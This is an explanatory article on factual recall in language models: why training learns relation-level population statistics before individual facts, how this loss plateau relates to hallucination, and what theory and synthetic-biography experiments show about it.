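# Why language models learn population statistics before individual facts, and what this explains about hallucination

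## Facts, guesses and the loss a model is trained on

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that computes how probable each possible next word is. When asked about a person or a place, it sometimes produces a fluent answer of the right kind that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. One explanation is the order in which models learn. Small models trained to recall facts learn what is common for a kind of question, such as which cities people tend to come from, well before they learn the answer for any one person, and in between they can only guess. Another explanation is statistical and concerns facts that rarely appear in the training text.

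In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a test from May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

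The example alone does not show what went wrong. The date may be missing from the training text, or appear too rarely for the model to have stored it. The model may also have stored the date and failed to produce it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have stored the right one. Or a later stage of training may have taught the model to guess by rewarding it for guessing. If the app picks answers in proportion to their probability, a model that put 90 percent on one date would give three different dates in three attempts less than 3 percent of the time. A firmly stored wrong date is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the others remain possible.

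Language models sometimes give false answers even when the prompt contains all the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A related model that spells the word out step by step counts correctly. The errors that matter for the learning-order explanation are about facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from the question and must have stored to answer reliably.

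### What the loss measures

A fact of this kind consists of a *subject* (who or what it is about), a *relation* (what the question asks) and an *attribute* (the answer). If Ada was born in Oslo, the subject is Ada, the relation is birth city and the attribute is Oslo. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) uses the same scheme and restricts it to relations with one right answer per subject. This excludes "a city in France", since Paris and Toulouse are both correct.

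A language model never receives facts laid out like that. It receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and training consists of predicting each token from the ones before it. The *cross-entropy loss* scores a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Kalai, write the loss on a text x as a sum over its tokens:

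loss(x) = −Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all texts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A probability of 1 on the right token gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, one hundredth gives 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent, the training procedure, computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each appearance of a given fact in the training stream is one *exposure*, and each exposure adjusts the parameters once.

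This score does not measure whether a text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text, provides examples of fluent language without labels marking them true or false. Still, when "Oslo" follows "Ada was born in", a model can get a low loss on that token only if the fact is stored in its parameters. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues base their measurements on this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They train models on invented biographies in which the name and the relation always come before the attribute, and track the loss on the attribute tokens alone.

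### Eight cities

Suppose a population comes from eight cities in equal numbers, with no pattern linking names to cities. The *marginal distribution* of a relation is how often each attribute occurs across the whole population, which here is one eighth for each city.

A model that has learned the marginal distribution but nothing about individuals gives each city a probability of 1/8. Its loss on the city token is −ln(1/8) = ln 8 = 2.08 nats, whoever the sentence is about. If it has to name a city, it will be right one time in eight. Such an answer is a *population guess*, which the model draws from the marginal distribution because it has not stored the subject's own attribute.

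No other set of probabilities does better without information about the subject. A model that cannot tell Ada from Ben must use the same probabilities q₁ to q₈ for both, and for everyone else. Its average loss is then

−(1/8)(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q₈) = −(1/8) ln(q₁q₂…q₈)

so the loss is lowest where the product of the eight probabilities is highest. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are all equal. That puts every q at 1/8 and the loss at ln 8.

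Favoring one city raises the loss. A model that gives Oslo a probability of one half and shares the rest equally among the other seven cities has an average loss of 2.40. One that gives Oslo 0.93 and the others 0.01 each has an average loss of 4.04, nearly double the minimum, because seven people in eight come from a city to which it gave a probability of only 0.01. Both models are still right one time in eight, so the loss distinguishes the hedged guess from the reckless one but accuracy does not.

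Real attributes are rarely distributed so evenly. If the cities have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, a model that knows nothing about the subject does best by matching those shares, and its loss then equals the *entropy* of the distribution, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Predicting different shares q₁, q₂ and so on raises the loss by Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is never negative. Suppose half the population comes from Oslo and the other seven cities divide the other half equally. The entropy falls to 1.67 nats. A model that always names its most probable city is right half the time, while one that samples from its probabilities is right about 29 percent of the time, so how a system picks its answer affects how accurate its guesses look.

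Zucchet and colleagues call this entropy the *no-knowledge baseline*. A model whose average loss on the population falls below it must have stored something about particular people. The loss can stay at the baseline for a long stretch of training, called a *plateau*. In one experiment by Nichani and colleagues, each relation had eight possible answers, and a small model's loss levelled off at ln 8 before falling to zero.

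*Calibration* is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the answers turn out true. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. The eight-city guesser is wrong seven times in eight, but it is perfectly calibrated because it gives each city a probability of one eighth and is right one eighth of the time. The model that gives Oslo 0.93 is badly calibrated, and training can easily improve it by lowering that probability. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They group the answers to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the total probability the model gives the group with the group's true frequency. If the two differ, scaling the group's probabilities up or down lowers the loss. Cross-entropy training therefore pushes models toward calibration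 at least in this limited sense, which checks one cut-off and not every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues start from this result when they argue that a calibrated model must err on rare facts.

### Why training on facts does not teach "I don't know"

A person who could only guess the city would admit to not knowing. A model trained only on statements of fact doesn't learn to give that reply, because in its training text "Ada was born in" is always followed by a city. Any probability it gave to "I don't know" would leave less for the cities. If the eight-city model gave half its probability to "I don't know" and one sixteenth to each city, its loss would rise from 2.08 to 2.77 nats, and gradient descent would undo the change. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no false statements, as Kalai and colleagues note, but its loss on text that states birth cities would be infinite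 because it would give those cities zero probability.

Ordinary text contains some admissions of ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most hallucinations would remain even with ample abstentions in the training data. The eight-city case suggests why. Suppose one biography in ten says that the birthplace is unknown, with no pattern as to whose. A model that has stored no facts about the individual people then gets the lowest loss by giving "unknown" a probability of one tenth for everyone. In the text, "unknown" reflects a gap in the biographer's sources, which is unrelated to which facts the model has stored.

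Later stages of training can teach a model to abstain. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 percent of the questions and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent and got 75 percent wrong. The older model still scores slightly higher on accuracy, 24 percent to 22, which is the basis for Kalai and colleagues' claim that common scoring rules reward guessing. DeepSeek-V3 had also been through later training when it gave the three birthdays, so its failure to abstain is not evidence about pretraining alone.

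### Two meanings of hallucination

The literature uses "hallucination" to mean either a plausible answer that is false or a false answer to which the model gave high probability. OpenAI uses both senses within a few lines, first describing a model that "confidently generates an answer that isn't true" and then defining hallucinations as plausible but false statements.

The eight-city guesser shows how much these two senses differ. If it outputs the false statement that Ada comes from Lima, it has hallucinated in the first sense, as it will for seven people in eight. It never hallucinates in the second sense, because it gives no city a probability above 1/8. A different model might give Lima 0.9 for Ada. That is an *overconfident error*, a false answer given more probability than such answers warrant. Both models may print the same sentence in the same assured tone, so a reader could tell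 them apart only by seeing the probabilities or asking several times.

Papers on this subject can seem to contradict each other for that reason. Nichani and colleagues call the plateau a hallucination stage because the model's answers during it fit the relation but are mostly wrong. Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucinations" to mean overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data, and report that these appear only once the model begins to acquire knowledge of individuals, which is when the plateau ends. Both findings can be true of the same model. It is clearer to use "hallucination" for any plausible false answer and to state the probability separately.

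Large models do assign high probability to some false answers. *HACK* (2025) tested models on questions they sometimes got wrong despite having the right answer stored. Between 9 and 43 percent of these hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The figures exclude questions for which the model had no stored answer, so they do not measure how often a model is overconfident about a person it knows nothing about.

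### How a weight matrix can hold a fact

To get below the baseline, a model has to store something for each subject. The standard simple picture of this storage is an *associative memory*, a weight matrix or small network that maps an input vector (the key) to an output vector (the value). The idea dates to 1972 work by James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the weight matrices of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

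Give each input x a vector e(x) and each possible output y a vector u(y), and let f(x) be the correct output for x. The memory is the sum

W = Σₓ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

where each term is an *outer product*, a table in which every entry of u multiplies every entry of e. To read the memory, multiply W by e(x), then score each output by the dot product of its vector with the result. The highest score wins.

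For example, suppose Ada comes from Oslo and Ben from Lima. Let e(Ada) = (1, 0), e(Ben) = (0, 1), u(Oslo) = (0, 1) and u(Lima) = (1, 0). The term for Ada is a 2-by-2 matrix with a single 1 at the lower left, the term for Ben has a single 1 at the upper right, and W is their sum. Multiplying W by e(Ada) gives (0, 1), the vector for Oslo, so Oslo scores 1 and Lima scores 0.

A language model turns scores into probabilities with the *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If Oslo scores 1 and the alternative scores 0, Oslo gets a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. Multiplying the weights W by five raises the probability to 0.993. Oslo, the right answer, scores highest in both cases, but increasing the weights further would still lower the loss.

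Gradient descent builds such a matrix by itself. In the setting of Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, one exposure to "Ada, Oslo" changes W by a small multiple of

(u(Oslo) − Σₖ p(k) u(k)) e(Ada)ᵀ

where p(k) is the probability the model currently gives to city k. The update adds the right city under Ada's key and subtracts every city in proportion to the model's present belief in it. When Oslo's probability nears 1 the two parts cancel and learning stops.

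Ada's and Ben's keys are at right angles, so neither disturbs the other, but a d-by-d matrix has room for only d such keys. Random vectors overlap slightly, by about 1/√d, and each overlap mixes a little of one person's answer into another's. Nichani and colleagues prove that recall can tolerate this interference up to roughly d² items, ignoring logarithmic factors. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derive the exact limit for large d: the maximum number of items p satisfies p ln p = d²/2. The best weights store more items than a plain sum of outer products because they raise each correct score only just above its strongest competitor.

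A question about Ada's birth city contains two keys, one for Ada and one for the relation. A linear memory adds together what it has stored under each key. The "Ada" key may hold Oslo, her employer and her university, while the "birth city" key holds all eight cities, so Oslo is the only answer stored under both. Nichani and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer, that gradient descent learns what is stored under the relation first.

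## Why gradient descent learns the relation before the subject

A training example about Ada's birth city changes the model's weights for "Ada" and for "birth city". An example about Ben's birth city also changes the "birth city" weights, but not the "Ada" weights. With a thousand people, one pass through the birth-city examples adjusts the "birth city" weights a thousand times and the "Ada" weights once. Nichani and colleagues use this difference in frequency to prove that the model learns the relation first.

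### The task and the model

Their task has S subjects and R relations. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no answer belongs to two relations, so a city is never also an employer. To make a training sequence, they pick a subject and a relation at random and put them at two random places in a string of T tokens. They fill the other places with *noise tokens*, which have nothing to do with the answer, and close the string with a fixed end marker. The model has to predict the answer that follows, so it must pick out the two useful tokens from the noise and store all S × R facts.

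The model is a single *attention head*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. Nichani and colleagues simplify it in two ways. They leave out the softmax that normally makes the attention weights positive and makes them add up to one, which gives *linear attention*. They also choose token vectors that are all at right angles to each other, which rules out interference. Only two kinds of weight then matter. The key-query weight k(z) sets how much attention the head pays to token z, and the output-value weight v(a, z) sets how much z adds to the score of answer a:

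score(a) = Σ k(z) v(a, z), summed over the tokens z in the string

A softmax over the answers turns the scores into probabilities. Each token affects the prediction only through the product of its two weights, so a token with tiny weights has almost no effect.

The theorems are about *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is the average over every string the task can produce, so the model in effect trains on unlimited data, in which each fact appears at exactly its expected frequency.

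### The two theorems

Theorem 5 of the paper shows that, for any positive number δ, however small, the loss eventually stays below δ. The model therefore ends up giving the right answer to every question with probability close to 1. The theorem does not give an estimate of how long this takes.

Theorem 6 concerns the way there. Write p*(a|r) for the marginal distribution of relation r and p̂(a) for the probability the model gives to a. Nichani and colleagues assume that all pairs of subject and relation are equally frequent, that S is at least 8R√(2D), and that there are at least 4R√(2D)T different noise tokens. Then for any target accuracy ε, if training starts from small enough weights, at some moment

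Σₐ (p*(a|r) − p̂(a))² ≤ ε²

for every string that contains r. Until then, the weights of all subject and noise tokens stay below √α, where α is the size of the initial weights.

At that moment, the model gives the same probabilities for Ada's birth city as for Ben's, so every answer is a guess based on population statistics. In an example from Nichani and colleagues, a model at this stage, asked for the capital of France, would name the capital of a random country.

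### How small weights grow

The reason lies in the equations for the weights. Let f(z) be the share of strings that contain the subject or relation token z. Gradient flow changes the weights of z at the rates

dv(a, z)/dt = k(z) g(a, z)

dk(z)/dt = Σₐ v(a, z) g(a, z)

where g(a, z) is f(z) times a difference: how often a is the true answer in strings containing z, minus the average probability the model gives to a in those strings. As in the simple associative memory, the update adds the right answers and subtracts the model's present belief.

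The rate also depends on the weights themselves. The attention weight k changes at a rate proportional to v, and v changes at a rate proportional to k. While both are tiny, they grow exponentially, at a rate that depends partly on the frequency f(z). If the weights start small enough, a moderate difference in growth rates becomes a very large difference in weights.

The two kinds of weight also stay tied together. Multiply the first equation by 2v(a, z) and sum over the answers, then multiply the second by 2k(z). The right-hand sides are now identical, so the quantity

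k(z)² − Σₐ v(a, z)²

never changes during training. Nichani and colleagues start every v at α and every k at α√(|A| + 1), where |A| is the total number of answers. The conserved quantity is then α², and k(z) can never fall below α.

The proof of Theorem 5 needs this. Training eventually reaches points where the gradient is arbitrarily small, and the proof shows that the loss must be small there too. For example, Lima is a wrong answer for Ada's birth city. It is never the true answer in a string containing Ada, so the gradient on v(Lima, Ada) is k(Ada) times f(Ada) times the average probability the model gives to Lima in Ada's strings. The attention weight k(Ada) is at least α, so a tiny gradient means a tiny probability for Lima. Ada's employer is also a wrong answer. It occurs with Ada but never with "birth city", so the same argument applies to the weight linking the employer to "birth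 city". Every wrong answer fails to fit either the subject or the relation, so the probabilities of all wrong answers eventually become tiny.

The proof of Theorem 6 shows that the relation weights grow from near zero and then stay large, and that the predictions approach the marginal distribution. It also bounds how much the subject and noise weights can grow in that time.

### Frequency against information

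The early growth rates are easy to calculate when every relation has exactly D answers and all of them are equally common. There are then RD answers in total, and an untrained model gives each a probability of 1/(RD). In strings containing "birth city", each of the D cities is the true answer with frequency 1/D. The growth rate is the length of the vector g, which comes to

relation: (1/R) √(1/D − 1/(RD))

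In strings containing Ada, the true answer is one of her R attributes, each with frequency 1/R. The rate for her weights is

subject: (1/S) √(1/R − 1/(RD))

Dividing the first by the second gives

ratio = (S/R) √((R − 1)/(D − 1))

If the ratio is above 1, the model learns the relation first.

With 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the rates are 0.077 for the relation and 0.029 for the subject, a ratio of about 2.6. Each relation appears in four times as many strings as each subject, but the ratio is less than 4 because the subject carries more information each time it appears. "Ada" narrows the 32 possible answers to 4, while "birth city" narrows them only to 8.

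A factor of 2.6 is enough to produce a separate stage of training because it sits in an exponent. Suppose all weights start at 0.00001. The relation weights reach 1 after about 160 units of time. By then the subject weights have grown only about fiftyfold, to 0.0005. The score contains the product of two such weights, so the subject's contribution to it is less than a millionth. The subject weights don't reach 1 until about time 420.

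Noise tokens hardly grow because each answer is as common in strings that contain a given noise token as it is overall. An untrained model's predictions therefore already match the frequencies, and g is zero.

Learning the relation does not change how fast the subject's weights grow either. On the plateau, the model gives each city a probability of 1/8 when the question is about birth cities, and each employer 1/8 when it is about employers. Averaged over the four relations, every answer in Ada's strings still gets 1/32, as at the start. The weights for Ada therefore keep growing at the same rate while the loss is flat, and the loss falls only when they are large enough to affect the scores. Zucchet and colleagues found something similar in language models trained on synthetic biographies, where the attention circuits for recall form during the plateau.

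In this symmetric case the loss splits exactly into two parts:

loss = ln(1 + (R − 1)e⁻ˣ) + ln(1 + (D − 1)e⁻ʸ)

Here x is how far the relation token raises the scores of its own D answers above the rest, and y is how far the subject token raises the scores of its own R answers. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding split for tasks in which every fact has its own answer. At the start, x and y are both zero and the loss is ln R + ln D. If x grows first, the ln R term vanishes and the loss levels off at ln D, the no-knowledge baseline.

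If y grows first, the loss levels off at ln R instead. The model then limits its predictions to answers that belong to Ada but can't pick out the one that fits the question, so it may give her employer as her birth city. The next table shows how the order depends on S, R and D.

| Subjects S | Relations R | Answers per relation D | Ratio | Learned first | Loss on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
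| 16 | 4 | 8 | 2.6 | relation | ln 8 = 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 164 | relation | ln 8 = 2.08 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 1.9 | relation | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 1 | both together | no plateau |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.29 | subject | ln 64 = 4.16 |

A relation cannot have more different answers than there are subjects, so D is at most S. By the formula, the ratio is therefore above 1 whenever there are at least two relations and more subjects than relations. The order can reverse only when there are more relations than subjects, as in a file that records 64 facts about each of four people. Even then it may not reverse, as the case with 8 subjects and 16 relations shows. Text about people usually covers far more people than kinds of question, so by the formula the relation comes first. Nichani and colleagues warn that the intermediate stage may look different unless there are many more subjects than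 relations.

### The experiment

Nichani and colleagues trained their linear attention model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, starting all weights at 0.00001. The loss began at ln 32, or 3.47, the value for a uniform guess among all 32 answers. It fell to the plateau at ln 8 and later to zero.

They also tracked a *relation-only loss*, which counts any answer of the right type as correct. A model asked for a birth city has a relation-only loss of zero if it gives all its probability to cities, even the wrong ones. A *subject-only loss* counts any answer that belongs to the right subject as correct. In a second run, they put the softmax back into the attention head and used random token vectors, which overlap. The relation-only loss again dropped to zero while the subject-only loss was still far from zero.

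Neither run meets the conditions of the theorem. With 4 relations and 8 answers, 8R√(2D) is 128 subjects, but the experiment had 16. The proof takes three conservative steps, each of which contributes a factor of 2 to the 8 in the condition. Nichani and colleagues bound the subject's growth rate by 2/S, although the early rate in this example is about 0.47/S. They allow about twice the time the relation weights need to escape from zero, so that the predictions can settle. They also require that by the end of that time the subject weights have covered at most half of the same growth on a logarithmic scale.

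The proof's requirement on the initial weights is even stricter. For a task with 32 answers, its constants would require weights with more than 10¹⁷ zeros after the decimal point, whereas the experiment used five decimal places. So the theorem establishes the order only in an extreme limit. The growth-rate calculation suggests that the order should hold well outside that limit, and the first run is consistent with this. For the second run, which used softmax attention and overlapping vectors, the only support for the order is the observed result.

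### The order depends on the optimizer

Few language models are trained with plain gradient descent. The most common optimizer is Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. A newer one, Muon, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction in which the gradient has a component. The explanation above relies on the advantage that frequent tokens get from their larger gradients, and both optimizers reduce that advantage.

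Li and colleagues studied this with the same linear attention model, but in their version each combination of subject and relation has its own answer, so D equals S. They measured how long the relation part and the subject part of the prediction each take to reach a given accuracy. Under gradient flow, the subject part takes about √(S/R) times as long as the relation part, ignoring logarithms. The growth-rate formula gives nearly the same factor when D equals S. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, it gives 1.95, and Li and colleagues' simulation gave about 2. The square-root rule also held in their simulations with fewer subjects than relations, so there the model learned the subject part first.

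An idealized version of Muon shrinks the factor to about 1. The gradient for the output-value matrix has a strong part for relations and a weak part for subjects, and Muon gives both the same strength. The model still needs both parts to answer correctly, but it no longer takes much longer to learn the subject part.

The results for Adam are less clear-cut. Li and colleagues used a common idealization of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every parameter moves at the same speed. The learning times then depend on how the token vectors lie relative to the coordinate axes. If each token has its own axis, the model learns both parts in about the same time. If some of the vectors are spread evenly over many axes, the subject can take about √R times as long as the relation, or the relation can take about √S times as long as the subject. The vectors are at right angles to each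 other in all of these arrangements, and under gradient flow the choice of arrangement would make no difference.

The relation-first order therefore depends on the training method. Frequency produces it when the size of a step is proportional to the gradient, but an optimizer that equalizes the steps can weaken or even reverse it. Adam reverses the order in an idealized model with specially built vectors, but this is little evidence of what Adam does in a full transformer.

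### Limited data and overlapping vectors

The assumptions of unlimited data and of token vectors at right angles are both unrealistic. A given person may appear only a few times in a real data set, and language models store more items than there can be vectors at right angles to one another.

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions, but for a simpler task. Each string contains one informative token among random ones. The model has to find this token, which is marked by a special direction in its vector, and map it to its label. The paper analyzes three gradient steps, first on the value matrix, then on the attention weights, then on the value matrix again. The attention weights cannot learn anything useful until the value matrix has stored a first rough association, which is the same mutual dependence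 as between k and v above.

Whether the model succeeds depends on whether the attention step picks up the mark or gets lost in noise. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, L the length of the strings, N the number of training examples and d the dimension of the vectors. For a model with attention only, Vural and colleagues prove that learning succeeds if, ignoring logarithms,

d² ≥ max(V, V^(2/3) L^(8/3) / N^(4/3))

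The first term reflects the storage limit of a d-by-d matrix. The second comes from learning from limited data, and it rises steeply with string length. More examples can make up for fewer dimensions. When L grows in proportion to V and N is only slightly larger than V, the number of parameters needed grows roughly as V². In their experiments, the measured exponent was 2.02, and it fell to 1.42 when they increased N to V^1.5.

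They also prove a lower bound for a broader class of methods that access the data only through noisy versions of the untrained attention head's output. All of these methods fail if N is too small compared with V·min(1, L/d²), so some of the difficulty comes from the data rather than the particular training procedure. When they trained the model with Adam for 16 passes through the data, the same kind of trade-off remained, although the exponents changed and longer training brought the storage capacity close to the optimum.

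Limited data should strengthen the relation-first order, because the signal for "birth city" averages over many people, while the signal for Ada comes from a handful of strings and is noisier. Vural and colleagues' results cannot confirm this, because their task has no separate relation token and so no marginal distribution for the model to learn first. Their three steps are also too few to show a model entering and leaving a plateau. They do show that gradient descent can find the informative token and store its label under more realistic conditions, as the second stage of Nichani and colleagues' account requires.

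### A plateau with a different cause

The loss can stay flat even when the model isn't making population guesses. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that already has all the facts stored in a fixed part of the network, so training changes only the attention weights. A prompt gives the model two examples, such as Ada with Oslo and Ben with Lima, and then a third person. The model has to work out which relation links the examples, name it, and then recall the third person's answer.

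In the simplest case, with three subjects, three answers and six relations, the model first learns to ignore the third person when inferring the relation. It spreads its attention equally over the two names and the two cities, so it cannot distinguish the right relation from one that pairs Ada with Lima and Ben with Oslo, and it gives each a probability of one half. The model is then at a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Huang and colleagues add a small random change to the weights, which makes the attention to the two pairs slightly unequal. Further training enlarges the difference, and the model settles on the right relation.

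The plateau in Nichani and colleagues' model is also related to a saddle point. If the subject weights were exactly zero, both of their growth rates would be zero, and the model would never stop guessing from the marginal distribution. Any small nonzero starting weight lets it escape without an added disturbance. The errors also differ in cause, since Huang and colleagues' model has stored every fact but has not determined which relation the prompt is about, while Nichani and colleagues' model, on its plateau, has identified the relation but not yet stored the subject's answer.

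### When wording expresses the relation

Nichani and colleagues give each relation its own token, which makes it easy to identify. Ordinary sentences can express "birth city" in many ways, often spread over several words. If the relation were hard to recognize, the model might no longer learn it before the subject.

In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on data without relation tokens. Between each subject and its attribute they placed 80 filler tokens, which they called grammar. They drew each filler token at random, with probabilities that depended on the previous token and the type of attribute, so the only clue to the relation was which tokens tended to follow which. With 256 subjects and 8 types of attribute, the model still learned to produce the right type of attribute before it learned to produce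 the exact one.

To test ordinary wording, Li and colleagues trained Pythia, a small language model with 35 million parameters, on questions and answers about 8,192 invented people with six attributes each (49,152 facts), using several phrasings for each question. Whether they trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the gradient from small random batches), AdamW (a variant of Adam) or Muon, the model rarely gave an answer of the wrong type, and nearly all its errors were answers that belonged to someone else. These errors hardly declined before step 10,000 with stochastic gradient descent. They began to fall much earlier with Muon, and at a point between the two with AdamW. After step 30,000, all three had reached similar accuracy. Muon shortened the stage in which this model guessed from population statistics, but the model still learned the relation before the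 subject.

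## What happens in language models trained on synthetic biographies

Nobody knows exactly how often a commercial language model's training data states that Marie Curie came from Warsaw, or in how many wordings. So researchers who want to follow the learning of facts from the first training step invent people, generate their biographies by computer and train a model on those. Zucchet and colleagues did this to find out how long a model predicts from population statistics before it learns individual facts, what changes inside it during that time, and what ends this stage.

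### The invented population

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced the data set in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. Their program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person and picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates.

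To test when a model can use what it has read, Allen-Zhu and Li trained one on a single biography per person, then on questions and answers about some of the people. When they asked it about the rest, it answered almost none of the questions, though it could continue those people's biographies word for word. Accuracy rose considerably when the training text included several versions of each biography, with different wording or sentence order. A model can therefore recite a sentence without having stored the fact in a form it can use to answer questions.

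Zucchet and colleagues allow for this in their version of the data. They have 25 templates for each attribute and use 20 for training. They keep the other 5 for testing, so the model has to produce the right city after a phrase it has never seen. The sentences give the person's full name, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai".

In the main experiment, a transformer with 44 million parameters was trained on biographies of 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies in each step. That makes 2,048,000 biographies, or about 32 per person. With 20 training templates, a person's birth city appears in any one wording only once or twice, so memorizing whole sentences would be an inefficient way to lower the loss.

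### Three phases

The no-knowledge baseline follows from the lengths of the lists that supply the attributes. Two lists have 800 entries, and three others have 500, 200 and 100. A birth date combines one of 200 years, 12 months and 31 days, which gives 74,400 possibilities. If all values in a list are equally common, the average entropy over the six attributes is

(ln 74,400 + 2 ln 800 + ln 500 + ln 200 + ln 100)/6 = 6.78 nats

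This is the entropy of a choice among about 880 equally likely answers. A model at the baseline gets roughly one attribute in 300 right, and nearly all of its correct answers come from the shorter lists. Population guesses are therefore far less useful here than in the eight-city example.

Zucchet and colleagues found that training went through three phases. In the brief first phase, the model learned the language of the biographies and the marginal distributions of the attributes, and the loss on the attribute tokens fell to about the no-knowledge baseline. The loss stayed there during the second phase, a plateau. In the third phase, it dropped below the baseline as the model began to recall the attributes of individual people. Nichani and colleagues proved the same order for their simplified transformer, but Zucchet and colleagues' model had to recognize each relation from English phrases.

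The length of the plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people. The model reads 128 biographies per step, so reading as many biographies as there are people takes 500 steps with 64,000 people and 1,000 steps with 128,000. Doubling the population therefore roughly doubles the number of steps on the plateau but hardly changes how many times the model has seen each person's biography by the end of it. If the number of training steps is fixed, a larger population leaves fewer steps for learning individual facts after the plateau, and with enough people, training ends before the model leaves the plateau.

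The three phases also appeared when Zucchet and colleagues changed the training settings and when they used a recurrent architecture, which reads text in order and carries information forward in a running state. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a plateau on biographies of 100,000 people. At that stage, the model had learned the template tokens but had only begun to learn the tokens that identify the subjects.

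### Why the loss stays flat

Some of the plateau is unavoidable, because a model cannot recall a fact it has never seen. Biographies come up at random, so after 500 steps about 37 percent of the 64,000 people have not appeared. A single exposure also changes the weights only slightly, and the model may need several before it can distinguish the right city from 799 others. This need for repeated exposures fits the plateau's near-proportional growth with the number of people. It doesn't explain why the number of exposures needed changed when Zucchet and colleagues altered the model's attention or the mix of people.

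Another explanation is that the model is near a saddle point of the loss, as Nichani and colleagues' model is during its plateau. This accounts for the flat curve, but it doesn't identify which weights in an eight-layer network are delaying learning in the others.

In the third explanation, the obstacle is the path between a person's name and the attribute. To recall an attribute, a transformer has to move information from one position in the text to another. Early layers combine the tokens of a name, such as "James", "Frida" and "Zhu", at the position of the last token. The feedforward layers, which process each position separately, then look up what the model has stored about that person. A later attention layer copies the result to the position just before the attribute, where the model predicts the attribute.

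Training corrects the weights by passing the error back along the same path. The error arises at the position just before the attribute, and an attention head passes it back to each earlier position in proportion to the attention that position gets. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, a name token gets only a hundredth of the correction it would get with full attention. The feedforward layers then learn very slowly what to store for James Frida Zhu. Until they have stored something useful for that name, attending to it does little to reduce the error, so training does little to increase the head's attention to it.

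These explanations are compatible. The mutual dependence between attention and storage can create a saddle point, and repeated exposures slowly move the model away from it.

### Attention patching

To test whether attention holds up learning, Zucchet and colleagues developed a method called attention patching. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position in a text draws on the positions before it. The method transfers these patterns from one model to another:

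1. Train a reference model in the usual way and save copies of it at different points in training.
2. Take one of these copies and a new model that has not yet learned anything.
3. Run both on the same biographies, and in the new model replace the attention patterns with those that the copy produces for the same text.
4. Train the rest of the new model as usual and measure how quickly it learns the attributes.
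5. Repeat the experiment with a copy from another point in training.

The new model gets the reference model's attention patterns, which determine where to look in the text, but none of its stored facts. Differences between the runs therefore show how useful those patterns were at each point in the reference model's training.

Attention patterns from later in the reference model's plateau made the new model learn faster, so the reference model's attention had been improving while its loss was flat. This is direct evidence that the circuit for recall forms during the plateau. It is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and loss, because Zucchet and colleagues changed the attention and saw the speed of learning change.

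Attention patterns from early in training were worse than those of an untrained model. An untrained model spreads its attention roughly evenly, so the name gets a small share. In the first phase, the model learns the marginal distributions, which requires knowing the relation but not the person. Its attention shifts toward words such as "native of", which reveal that the answer is a city, and the name loses even its small share. A new model given these patterns gets almost no information about whose biography it is reading. Learning population statistics therefore makes it harder, for a while, to learn about individuals.

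*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports a similar result for small transformers on algorithmic tasks. Attention improved before the loss fell, and intervening on the attention changed the length of the plateau. But the obstacle is probably not specific to attention, because the recurrent architecture also went through a plateau on the biographies. A recurrent network must learn to keep the name in its running state until the attribute appears, which may cause a similar delay.

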